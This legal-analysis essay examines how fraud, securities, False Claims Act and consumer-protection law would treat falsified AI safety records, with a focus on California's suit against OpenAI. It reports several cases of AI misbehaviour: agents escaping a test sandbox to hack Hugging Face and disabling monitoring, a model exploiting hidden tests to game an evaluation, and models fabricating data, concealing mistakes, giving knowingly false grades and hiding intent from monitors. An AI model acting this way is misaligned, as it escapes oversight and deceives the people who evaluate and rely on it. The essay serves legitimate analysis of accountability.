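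A wire fraud scheme must also target money or property. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court threw out convictions over lies in an application for a state gambling licence, because an unissued licence is not the state's property. A developer that sends a false score only to a regulator, to avoid a restriction on its model, would have a similar defence, so prosecutors would have to use the laws against false statements to officials instead. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the court added that depriving people of information they need for a business decision isn't enough either.

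This limit matters most for junior staff. An engineer who takes ten points off a score to spare the team a delay may not have thought about customers' money, whereas an executive who sends a false score to a customer clearly wants the sale.

### Investors in private shares and public offerings

Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, applies to shares in private companies as well as publicly traded ones. It would cover a frontier developer raising money from venture capitalists, or an employee selling shares to an outside fund.

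The lie must matter to a reasonable investor, whether or not it matters to public safety. The hacking score would probably qualify because the developer's framework barred it from selling a model that scored above 50 without more safeguards. An investor who saw the reported score of 47 would count on revenue that the company could not earn until it added those safeguards. A test of how often the model encourages self-harm might have much less effect on the share price, at least until someone sued, even if it mattered far more to the public.

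*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference by matching 1,901 AI incidents with the companies' filings at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not do so in its next regular filing. The filings had covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to things like democratic processes and the information people rely on. AI models did most of the classification, although their labels agreed closely with a human's on samples. The gaps suggest that securities law would miss many lies about safety. They do not show that the companies broke the law, since companies had to disclose only what mattered to investors.

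Silence is also hard to punish under securities law. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even if another rule required disclosure. Half-truths do violate it, and one common kind is a warning that something *might* happen when it already has. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had left its risk warnings unchanged after finding a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network. A developer would face the same argument if it warned investors that its models "could" act without authorisation when its logs showed they had done so dozens of times.

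Going public increases a developer's liability for errors. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) reports that OpenAI confidentially filed for a public offering in June 2026, the same month that SpaceX, which owns the Grok chatbot, went public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, a company must compensate buyers for losses caused by a material error in its registration statement, the document that describes the company to investors, even if the company was honest and careful. A developer whose grading program had a hidden bug could therefore owe nothing under SB 53, which has a good-faith exception, but a great deal under section 11. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly, so they have a reason to ask for the logs.

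Investors can't bring a section 11 claim over a confidential draft registration statement, only over the final version once it takes effect. A deliberate lie to the SEC in the draft could still violate the federal false-statements law.

### The staged orders at Nate

Federal prosecutors have treated a rigged demonstration of AI as fraud. In April 2025 they charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping company Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Nate's app was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on other companies' websites. According to EIN Presswire's *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement*, the indictment alleges that Saniger called the product "fully automated" and gave investors success rates of 93% to 97%, while contractors in the Philippines and Romania completed orders by hand.

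When investors tried the app, Saniger allegedly told the contractors to prioritize their orders so that they would go through quickly and reliably. The orders were real and the goods were presumably delivered, but the test was deceptive because it implied that the software had processed the orders and that ordinary customers got the same service.

The alleged cover-up helps prosecutors prove intent. They say Saniger had the contractors remove Nate's name from their social media profiles and told staff to keep the contractors' role secret. When a trade journal revealed the manual work, he allegedly told investors that the contractors only handled tasks such as payment risks and unusual cases. Someone who believed "fully automated" was a fair description would have little reason to hide the people doing the work. Saniger pleaded not guilty.

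A frontier developer could stage a safety demonstration in much the same way. It might invite an investor to try to get bomb-making instructions out of its chatbot while employees secretly watched the conversation and blocked bad answers. Every refusal the investor saw would be real, but other users would not get the same protection.

The government does not always treat such claims so harshly. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto, a restaurant-technology company that had also hidden the human work behind an "automated" product. The SEC alleged only negligence and imposed no financial penalty. EIN Presswire attributes the difference mainly to prosecutors' growing confidence about AI. The alleged orders to keep quiet and rigging of investors' tests seem at least as good an explanation, because they are evidence of a plan to deceive, not just of exaggeration.

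### Lies to government customers

If a federal agency buys the model, the developer also risks liability under the False Claims Act, which punishes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. An executive who signed an invoice certifying the hacking score, after hearing from two engineers that someone had altered it, could not avoid liability by refusing to look at the log.

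The company would owe three times the government's loss, plus roughly $14,000 to $29,000 per false claim. The loss is hard to measure. If the agency paid $10 million for a model that was worth $7 million given its true score, the loss would be $3 million, which triples to $9 million. But some courts have counted the whole price as the loss when a lie won the contract and the government got nothing of the kind it was trying to buy. Under that approach, the tripled loss would be $30 million.

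The False Claims Act does not require anyone to have been harmed. In 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security flaws while misrepresenting their cybersecurity. The Justice Department maintained that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. A similar theory would fit a case against a frontier developer that lied about its safeguards, even if no harm resulted.

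Materiality is again the most likely defence. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called the False Claims Act's materiality standard demanding. If an agency learns the true score and keeps paying, that is strong evidence that the score didn't matter to it. The act also wouldn't help a government evaluator that tests a model for free, because the developer has not claimed any money.

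### Deceptive claims and the FTC inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has an easier case to prove and weaker remedies. Under the FTC Act, it must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that any particular customer relied on the claim. The commission also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A developer that advertised a model as "tested against expert hackers" without running the test would violate the act even if the model later proved harmless.

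The commission's 2024 case against Evolv Technologies shows how this might work. Evolv sold AI-powered security scanners to schools, and the commission alleged that it had exaggerated how well they found weapons and ignored harmless objects. The settlement imposed no fine, but it barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

That outcome is typical because the FTC has limited powers over a first deceptive claim. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the commission's most convenient way of getting refunds for consumers. The commission can still seek refunds through a slower route if the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation usually become available only when a company breaks an existing order or a specific rule, so a developer with a clean record risks much less with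 its first false safety claim than with a later one.

In 2024, the privacy group EPIC filed a complaint about OpenAI with the FTC (EPIC, 2024). On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The inquiry does not itself accuse any company of wrongdoing. To bring a deception case over safety, the commission would have to identify particular claims and compare them with what each company's tests showed at the time. General alarm about models breaking out of tests would not be enough.

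### When a safety promise is only sales talk

A developer accused under any of these laws may argue that its statement was sales talk, meaning praise too vague for any reasonable person to rely on. "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" would probably qualify. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York rejected an investor suit over a health insurer's statements about its commitment to following regulations because the statements were too generic to rely on.

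A company's claim about its attitude to safety is much harder to disprove than a published injury rate, which company records can contradict. After an explosion killed 29 miners at the coal company Massey Energy in 2010, shareholders sued over its earlier safety claims, including its published injury rate. A judge refused to dismiss the case, which settled for $265 million. Prosecutors separately charged the chief executive, Don Blankenship, over a statement after the explosion that Massey did not "condone" safety violations. The jury acquitted him of the charges based on that statement but convicted him of conspiring to violate mine-safety rules.

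Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a public offering, investors can challenge a statement of opinion such as "we believe our safeguards are adequate" on three grounds. The speaker may not have believed it. The sentence may contain a false fact, as in "we believe our safeguards are adequate because they blocked every attack" when some attacks succeeded. Or it may omit something that readers would expect the speaker to have taken into account, such as a memo in which the company's own safety team concluded that the safeguards had failed.

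A federal statute shields many public companies from investor suits over forecasts and other forward-looking statements that carry meaningful warnings, but it doesn't cover initial public offerings (IPOs). A promise to "test every model before release" is therefore riskier in an IPO filing than in a later annual report.

Like SB 53, these rules reward vagueness. A developer can be sued for publishing a wrong test score but runs little legal risk if it publishes only its values. But a specific safety policy can help people outside the company even when it contains nothing false to sue over. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* argued in 2025 that published policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care in AI development.

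### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a safety evaluation of the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased model. Agents, copies of the models working on their own, escaped the isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that an independent review found that several hundred agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to cheat on the evaluation.

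Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue. In late September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, asking a San Francisco court to stop the company's technology from accessing other people's computers without permission. The nonprofit sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and lets plaintiffs base claims on violations of other laws, in this case the state's anti-hacking law. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit."

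The nonprofit says that, as far as it knows, no AI has hacked it. That is a problem for its claim because private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. Its best answer may be a 2023 decision in which California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association count staff time spent responding to an insurer's policy as such a loss. Spending on the lawsuit wouldn't count, so a court would have to decide whether the nonprofit also spent resources responding to the hacking.

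California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a 31-page complaint on November 16 with two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and the other for public nuisance. He does not need to show any loss. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

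### Strict controls and constant oversight

The claim closest to falsification is about OpenAI's public assurances. According to The Vanguard (2026), Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI said it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped.

"Strict controls" is close to sales talk, because people can disagree about how strict a control must be. "Constant oversight" is easier to disprove. The statement was false if nobody was watching the agents for part of the two and a half days that the attack allegedly lasted, which could be checked in the logs. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI also made the damaging admission after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

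The words "ignored or missed" would seriously weaken a wire fraud case, which requires intent to deceive, because a company that missed the signs had no such intent. They matter much less under California's Unfair Competition Law, where a practice is "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended.

OpenAI may do better by arguing that its customers didn't care. Someone who pays for ChatGPT to plan meals may never have read how the company tests unreleased models, and might not cancel after finding out. California could reply that businesses connect these models to their own systems and would want to know whether the developer can control them. This reply seems convincing for business customers but doubtful for many ordinary subscribers.

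OpenAI's past warnings could help either side. The complaint says OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state can use these warnings to show that OpenAI knew the danger. OpenAI can respond that it did not hide a risk it kept warning the public about, although a general warning about AI does not correct a false statement about how the company runs its own tests.

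### More than 80 losses of control

According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that agents slipped out of its control more than 80 times during testing. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents." IBTimes UK cautions that these were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control could presumably be anything from an agent visiting a forbidden website to a break-in.

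NPR reports that the figure is higher than what OpenAI had disclosed publicly, but that alone does not make the disclosures false. A developer that publishes accounts of 12 incidents without giving a total has not claimed that there were only 12, though readers may wrongly assume so. If it writes "these are the incidents we found" while its records list 80, the statement is misleading. The state's case therefore depends on OpenAI's exact words and on when it learned of each incident, and a court would need dates to judge either.

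### The alleged obstruction

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served an investigative subpoena around the end of the month. OpenAI said at the time that it looked forward to providing information, but the state's complaint accuses it of stonewalling. According to CyberScoop, as quoted by The Vanguard, the state says it received "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR.

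A limited response to a subpoena is not necessarily illegal. Companies often object that a subpoena is too broad or covers legally protected documents, and the state can ask a judge to order a fuller response. The suit came fewer than 50 days after the subpoena, which is not long for a large document request. If OpenAI had destroyed or altered records, that would be far more serious, but press accounts of the complaint include no such allegation.

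OpenAI would also have difficulty explaining any destruction of materials as routine. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early August and told him to preserve all materials related to the attack. After that letter, OpenAI could hardly say that it had no reason to expect an investigation.

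The alleged stonewalling may explain why Bonta sued so quickly. A lawsuit lets the state demand documents under a judge's supervision and question employees under oath. It also puts accusations on the public record before the state has the evidence to prove some of them.

### A nuisance claim that needs no lie

A public nuisance unreasonably interferes with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The state could win on this claim even if everything OpenAI published about safety was true, so a victory would provide little evidence of how the law treats false records.

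Deception can still strengthen a nuisance case. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous, and they had to pay to deal with the paint in older houses. That paint was already on the walls of a great many homes, whereas the Hugging Face attack hit one company hard, and the larger attacks the state fears, such as those on power grids and hospital systems, have not happened. OpenAI can argue that a risk of future harm is not yet a nuisance, while California can point to the other systems that agents allegedly entered, including government databases containing health information.

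### Why SB 53 is not one of the two claims

Press accounts of the complaint do not mention a claim under SB 53, even though that law bans false safety statements by frontier developers and Bonta is the official who enforces it. The penalties he requests are consistent with there being no such claim. He asks for $2,500 per violation, the figure in the Unfair Competition Law, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. The complaint could still cite SB 53 as one of the laws that made OpenAI's conduct "unlawful", but the accounts do not show whether it does.

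SB 53's narrow definitions are the most likely reason the state relied on the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53's main ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk. A claim that OpenAI supervised its tests closely may relate to such risk, but the company would dispute that. The state can avoid this dispute by suing under the Unfair Competition Law.

The state would face a similar problem under the incident-reporting rule, because the attack apparently injured nobody. The attack might still fit the category for models that deceive their developer, since Politico describes the agents as scheming to cover their tracks. But the state would have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk and prove that OpenAI failed to report the attack on time.

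SB 53's strongest provision for this case may be its penalty for large developers that break their own safety frameworks. Those frameworks must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, including models that evade oversight. To prove a violation, the state would need to know what OpenAI's staff did during the tests, and it says the company has withheld that kind of information. The state could add an SB 53 claim later if the evidence supports one.

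Politics may also have played a part. The Trump administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and a general consumer-protection law is a much less obvious target.

Bonta might also be able to claim that OpenAI broke a binding agreement, which would not require showing that anyone had been deceived. He cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 after the company signed an agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The reported claims do not rely on that agreement.

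### What the state wants, and OpenAI's reply

The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on what a court counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents is one violation and the two named defendants each owe $2,500 per violation, the total is $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But courts can also count each misleading message as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If a court counted one violation for each of a million Californians who received a misleading safety assurance, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. The state would have to prove how many people the assurance reached, and a judge could choose a much lower amount.

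California also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. These profits would be hard to calculate, since customers paid for finished products and the attack happened during research. The injunction may be the most useful remedy. It would force OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI could face contempt of court if it let the monitoring lapse.

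Florida's suit, filed in June over ChatGPT's alleged dangers to users, is more aggressive than California's. It names Altman personally, includes a claim for fraudulent misrepresentation and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). California's complaint does not name any executive.

OpenAI says the California suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It also says it has published technical and independent reports on the attack, told affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. The point about other laboratories could help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, where a court has to decide what is reasonable. It is a weak defence against the deception claim, because other companies' problems with their agents would not make OpenAI's assurances about its own tests true.

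OpenAI's point about publishing reports is more troubling for the state. The complaint uses OpenAI's disclosures against it, including an October report that internal agents had disabled monitoring. If a developer's frankest reports become the main evidence in a suit against it, other developers may be less frank in theirs. California can fairly answer that it is suing over what OpenAI said before the attack, and that it would not have needed to rely on blog posts if the company had answered the subpoena.

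No court appears to have ruled on the suit by the start of December. A late-November Reuters item, *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, mentions no decision. OpenAI may first ask the judge to dismiss the complaint, arguing that it would fail even if every allegation were true. The judge would then have to decide whether an assurance of "constant oversight" is specific enough to count as a lie.

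## Proving that a record was falsified

California can win its deception claim against OpenAI without showing that anyone meant to deceive, but prosecutors bringing criminal charges over a false record have to prove what someone at the company knew. A wrong test score is weak evidence of knowledge, because an honest developer can easily publish one.

### How two honest tests can disagree

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 47 of 100 hacking tasks, and an outside laboratory then gets 57 on the same tasks. Chance could explain the gap. If the model solves 52 on average and the tasks are independent and equally hard, two runs will differ by at least ten points about 18% of the time.

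The two testers may also have used different methods. A model that solves a task on 30% of attempts will solve it at least once in five independent attempts about 83% of the time, so a tester that allows five attempts will usually report a much higher score than one that allows a single attempt. A prompt that tells the model to check its work may help it catch a mistake that would otherwise end its attack, and a network scanner can help it find weaknesses it would otherwise miss. The version of the model can matter most, since one trained to refuse dangerous requests may score close to zero on tasks that an otherwise identical version would solve.

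An investigator needs the settings for both tests before concluding much from the gap between their results. Even if the settings match and the gap is far too large to be chance, the developer may have made an honest mistake.

### Three results from one test of GPT-5.6 Sol

The scoring rule alone can greatly change a result. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published three very different results from a single evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The evaluation measured the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

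METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model slipped code into its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The evaluation's result depended on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
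|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. But suppose a developer put only one of them in its model report.

A report that said only "time horizon: 11.3 hours" would give a genuine figure but would probably mislead. Transformer notes that this figure puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, and readers would take that comparison as settled. It would still be hard to prove that the developer chose the figure to deceive, because METR normally counts cheating as failure. The report would look much worse if the developer usually counted cheating as success and changed its rule after seeing a figure of 270 hours.

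The report would be fair with one more sentence explaining that the figure counts cheating as failure, that the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, and that the estimate exceeds 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

The figure of 71 hours is extremely uncertain, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and the top of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. A developer that published only the 71-hour figure would hide both the missing data and the width of the interval.

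A report of "more than 270 hours" would mislead a customer who wanted a model to write software within the rules. A security official might learn more from that figure than from 11.3 hours, since a model that exploits bugs to find hidden answers has shown a skill useful for hacking. But 270 hours is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

None of these three reports would be flatly false. The statement "METR found no cheating" would be, and an investigator could disprove it from METR's records. The meaning of a number reported without context is much easier to dispute.

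METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, relying partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. If a developer gives an outside tester a false score, the tester's honest conclusion may be wrong.

### What can show that someone knew

Few people write down that they are lying, so prosecutors usually ask a jury to infer knowledge from what people did.

Computing bills and job records can reveal test runs that a report left out. Developers can have good reasons to discard runs, such as a crash or a broken tool, so investigators should look at which runs are missing as well as how many. If a developer ran a test ten times and discarded five runs for reasons unrelated to their scores, the chance of discarding exactly the five highest would be 1 in 252.

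Edits to a log are suspicious, but developers also edit logs to correct real grading errors. An investigator can check whether a claimed error was real by using the repaired grading program to grade the saved transcripts again. If the developer says it changed ten successes to failures because of a bug in the program, the repaired program should mark the same ten as failures. If it still marks all ten as successes, the developer probably made up the bug.

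Internal messages are easy to misread without knowing what the recipient did next. "We need this under 50 by Thursday" could be a request to alter the recorded score or to finish the safeguards. The message is strong evidence of falsification if the recipient edited the log an hour later, but fairly good evidence of innocence if the recipient spent the week retraining the model and then retested it.

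A developer can also change the threshold instead of the score. If its model scores 57, it might openly raise its limit from 50 to 60, which is questionable but not a lie. According to the text reproduced by AGORA, SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its safety framework within 30 days and justify it. Backdating the change would be falsification, and so would giving a justification that the company knew was untrue. For example, the company might claim that new research had shown the old limit to be too strict, when its staff had discussed only a launch date in their messages.

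### Wilful blindness

In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that deliberate ignorance, or wilful blindness, counts as knowledge only if the person believes that a fact is highly likely to be true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The court said that recklessness and negligence were not enough. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

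An executive probably meets both conditions if two engineers report that someone altered the hacking score and the executive then orders the safety team to send only a one-page summary. An executive who is too busy to read the log and suspects nothing meets neither.

### Adding up what employees knew

Knowledge can also be split among a company's employees. Suppose an engineer knows that the final run scored 57, while the person writing the model report uses a score of 47 from an earlier run and believes it is the final one. If the engineer never reads the report, no single employee has all the information needed to see that it is wrong, although the company as a whole does.

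In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court in Boston let a jury combine what different employees knew when deciding what the bank knew. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. The court reasoned that a company should not escape liability by dividing knowledge among its employees.

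Other courts have resisted this approach when a law punishes lies. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a False Claims Act case, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government could not combine what innocent employees knew to prove that a company had knowingly made false claims.

The Washington court's approach seems better suited to laws against lying, since nobody at the company in the example lied, although they communicated badly. But it rewards a company for keeping its testers away from the people who write its reports. SB 53 reduces that reward, because a company that never compared its report with the log would struggle to argue that its mistake was reasonable. The dispute matters only when no single employee knew enough to be at fault. If one engineer changed the score partly to help the company, the company is generally liable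 for what that engineer did.

The same problem could affect reporting deadlines. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of 18 incidents involving AI agents, describes how an OpenAI team noticed agents behaving badly in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The team's warning did not lead to an adequate response. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20. If a law required a report within 72 hours of learning enough facts, a regulator might combine the May warning with the July 16 disclosure and count the 72 hours from July 16 instead of July 20. OpenAI could answer that nobody had yet connected the two.

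### When the model cheats or makes the false record

Sometimes an AI model, not an employee, creates the falsehood. In May 2026, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, an internal OpenAI model failed to obtain the county earnings data it needed for a task. It supplied nine values anyway and claimed to have copied them from a website's chart. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of the model wrote instructions to conceal mistakes into their own working summaries. One proposed inventing historical data and being "transparent only if asked". The copies often followed these instructions.

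Developers also use models to grade other models, so a score can be wrong because of the model that assigned it. In scenarios that researchers constructed to test conflicts between accurate grading and moral concerns, Claude models acting as judges assigned what Lemieux and Abouzeid call knowingly false labels to protect behaviour that the judges treated as morally important.

A case against an AI developer depends on what its staff knew and when, because the law does not treat a model as a person with a guilty mind. Some scholars have proposed attributing an algorithm's conduct to the company that runs it. Lemieux and Abouzeid list the idea for discussion, not as settled law.

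Suppose a grading model marks ten successful break-ins as failures, and the developer publishes a score of 47 instead of 57. If staff checked a sensible sample of the grades by hand and found nothing wrong, the company made an honest and probably reasonable mistake. If they checked nothing, the company may have been negligent, which is enough for a fine under the EU's AI Act. If an engineer discovered the false grades and told a manager, who published 47 anyway, the manager lied, even though a model produced the number.

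A general warning is harder to judge. Frontier developers know that models sometimes fabricate results, but wilful blindness requires a belief that a particular fact is highly likely. If a developer knows that about 2% of its grading records are false, it can still believe that any one of them is probably true. But it would be lying if it certified that every record in a set of 1,000 was accurate, because it would expect about 20 to be false.

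A model's own explanation is not reliable evidence either. During a hacking test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly stating in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic relied partly on such statements in July, when it blamed its incidents mainly on the test setup and other operational failures. In September it concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards believing it was in a simulation. In follow-up experiments, the model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. The need to correct the July account does not prove that Anthropic lied.

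Developers can lose the evidence in a model's written reasoning through training, even if they delete no files. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for expressing bad intentions in their reasoning. The models learned to hide those intentions and continued to misbehave. For this reason, METR praised OpenAI for not training its models against their written reasoning.

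### Records that developers must keep

Most of these ways of proving knowledge depend on the log having been kept, and SB 53 does not generally require developers to keep logs. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the act imposes no similar duty for test transcripts that the developer never planned to publish.

New York's amended RAISE Act has the same five-year rule for redactions, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. The version the governor first signed went further. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it would have required large developers to keep documentation about their safety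 rules for five years, show state officials unredacted versions, commission annual audits, and keep the audit reports for the life of the model plus five years.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill whose text the U.S. House of Representatives has published, would require very large developers to keep each outside assessment and the "materials supporting the report" for at least five years. That phrase could cover the logs an assessor relied on, but probably not a run the assessor never heard about.

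A better rule would require developers to keep the transcripts, settings and exact model version for every run of a required test. Developers could also send a regulator a digital fingerprint of the log on the day of the test. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the log, and it changes if anyone alters even one score. It would expose later edits, but not a score that someone had falsified before sending the fingerprint.

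### Outside testers and auditors

An outside tester who has the original model and its settings can repeat a test. The federal bill would let the Commerce Department order a new assessment of a very large developer at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings.

Developers have much more control over current voluntary tests. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. It warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

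Repeating a test cannot show whether runs are missing or why a score changed, but an auditor can investigate both. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to staff and to records of how a company allocates its computing power. Those records would be especially useful for detecting selective reporting, because every run uses computing power whether or not the company reports the result.

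Illinois's annual audits will be subject to rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also sets rules for access to information and keeping the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The federal bill would require audits too. Auditors would get access to a large developer's records, systems and staff, and the developer could not make their payment depend on the result. However, the developer could stop them from copying documents or taking notes. This would help prevent leaks, but an auditor who cannot keep a copy of a log may be unable to prove later that someone changed it. If a licensed assessor determined that a very large developer's earlier account of an assessment was no longer accurate or was materially misleading, the assessor would also have to tell the Commerce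 Department within seven days.

### Protection for employees who report

An employee who saw someone change a score may be the only witness who can explain why. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act and reports it. This protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but not to journalists.

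SB 53 defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs hacking tests would probably qualify. A database administrator who noticed an altered log might not, but could rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

The act also helps employees prove retaliation. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

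California's SB 53 also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the employee who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone the employee has accused. Illinois has similar requirements, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as going beyond California's even though SB 53 already contains them. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois also forbids developers to use contracts that stop covered employees from disclosing violations, as California does.

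New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there would have to rely on the state's general labour law. The federal bill has none either, which is a serious omission because its ban on false statements requires proof of knowledge, and employees are often the best source of that proof.

The False Claims Act protects people who sue on the government's behalf, and they can also receive a share of the money the government recovers. The former Illumina employee who brought the cybersecurity case against the company received $1.9 million of the settlement.

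### Incidents that nobody disclosed

Developers also miss incidents, so an incomplete public record does not show that anyone hid something. Lemieux and Abouzeid found that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two reported cases. If a model misbehaves once, a monitor that checks a random 20% of samples has at most a one-in-five chance of catching it. If the model misbehaves independently in ten samples, the chance of checking at least one rises to about 89%, but the monitor still has to recognise the problem. OpenAI's monitoring took six weeks to catch GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions to conceal mistakes.

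Outsiders have found earlier activity that developers had not reported. Transluce, an independent laboratory, studied records from the web-scanning service urlquery.net and traced activity by such agents back to March 2026, and possibly to November 2025. The earliest activity known before then was from May 2026. In the May and June records, Transluce found three occasions when agents had probed public data providers for security flaws, and it linked two of them to OpenAI's agents through shared targets, tactics and timing. OpenAI has since said that reviewing its large activity logs will take months.

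The study includes only incidents that someone noticed and disclosed, so it cannot show how many remain unknown. Only one source, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a total number of runs. It found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122, or about 8%, but that rate is weak evidence about ordinary use because the institute had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards.

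A company that knew about an incident and kept quiet concealed it only if the law required disclosure. Lemieux and Abouzeid think nearly every incident they studied falls outside California's narrow reporting duty, although they leave that question to a separate legal analysis.

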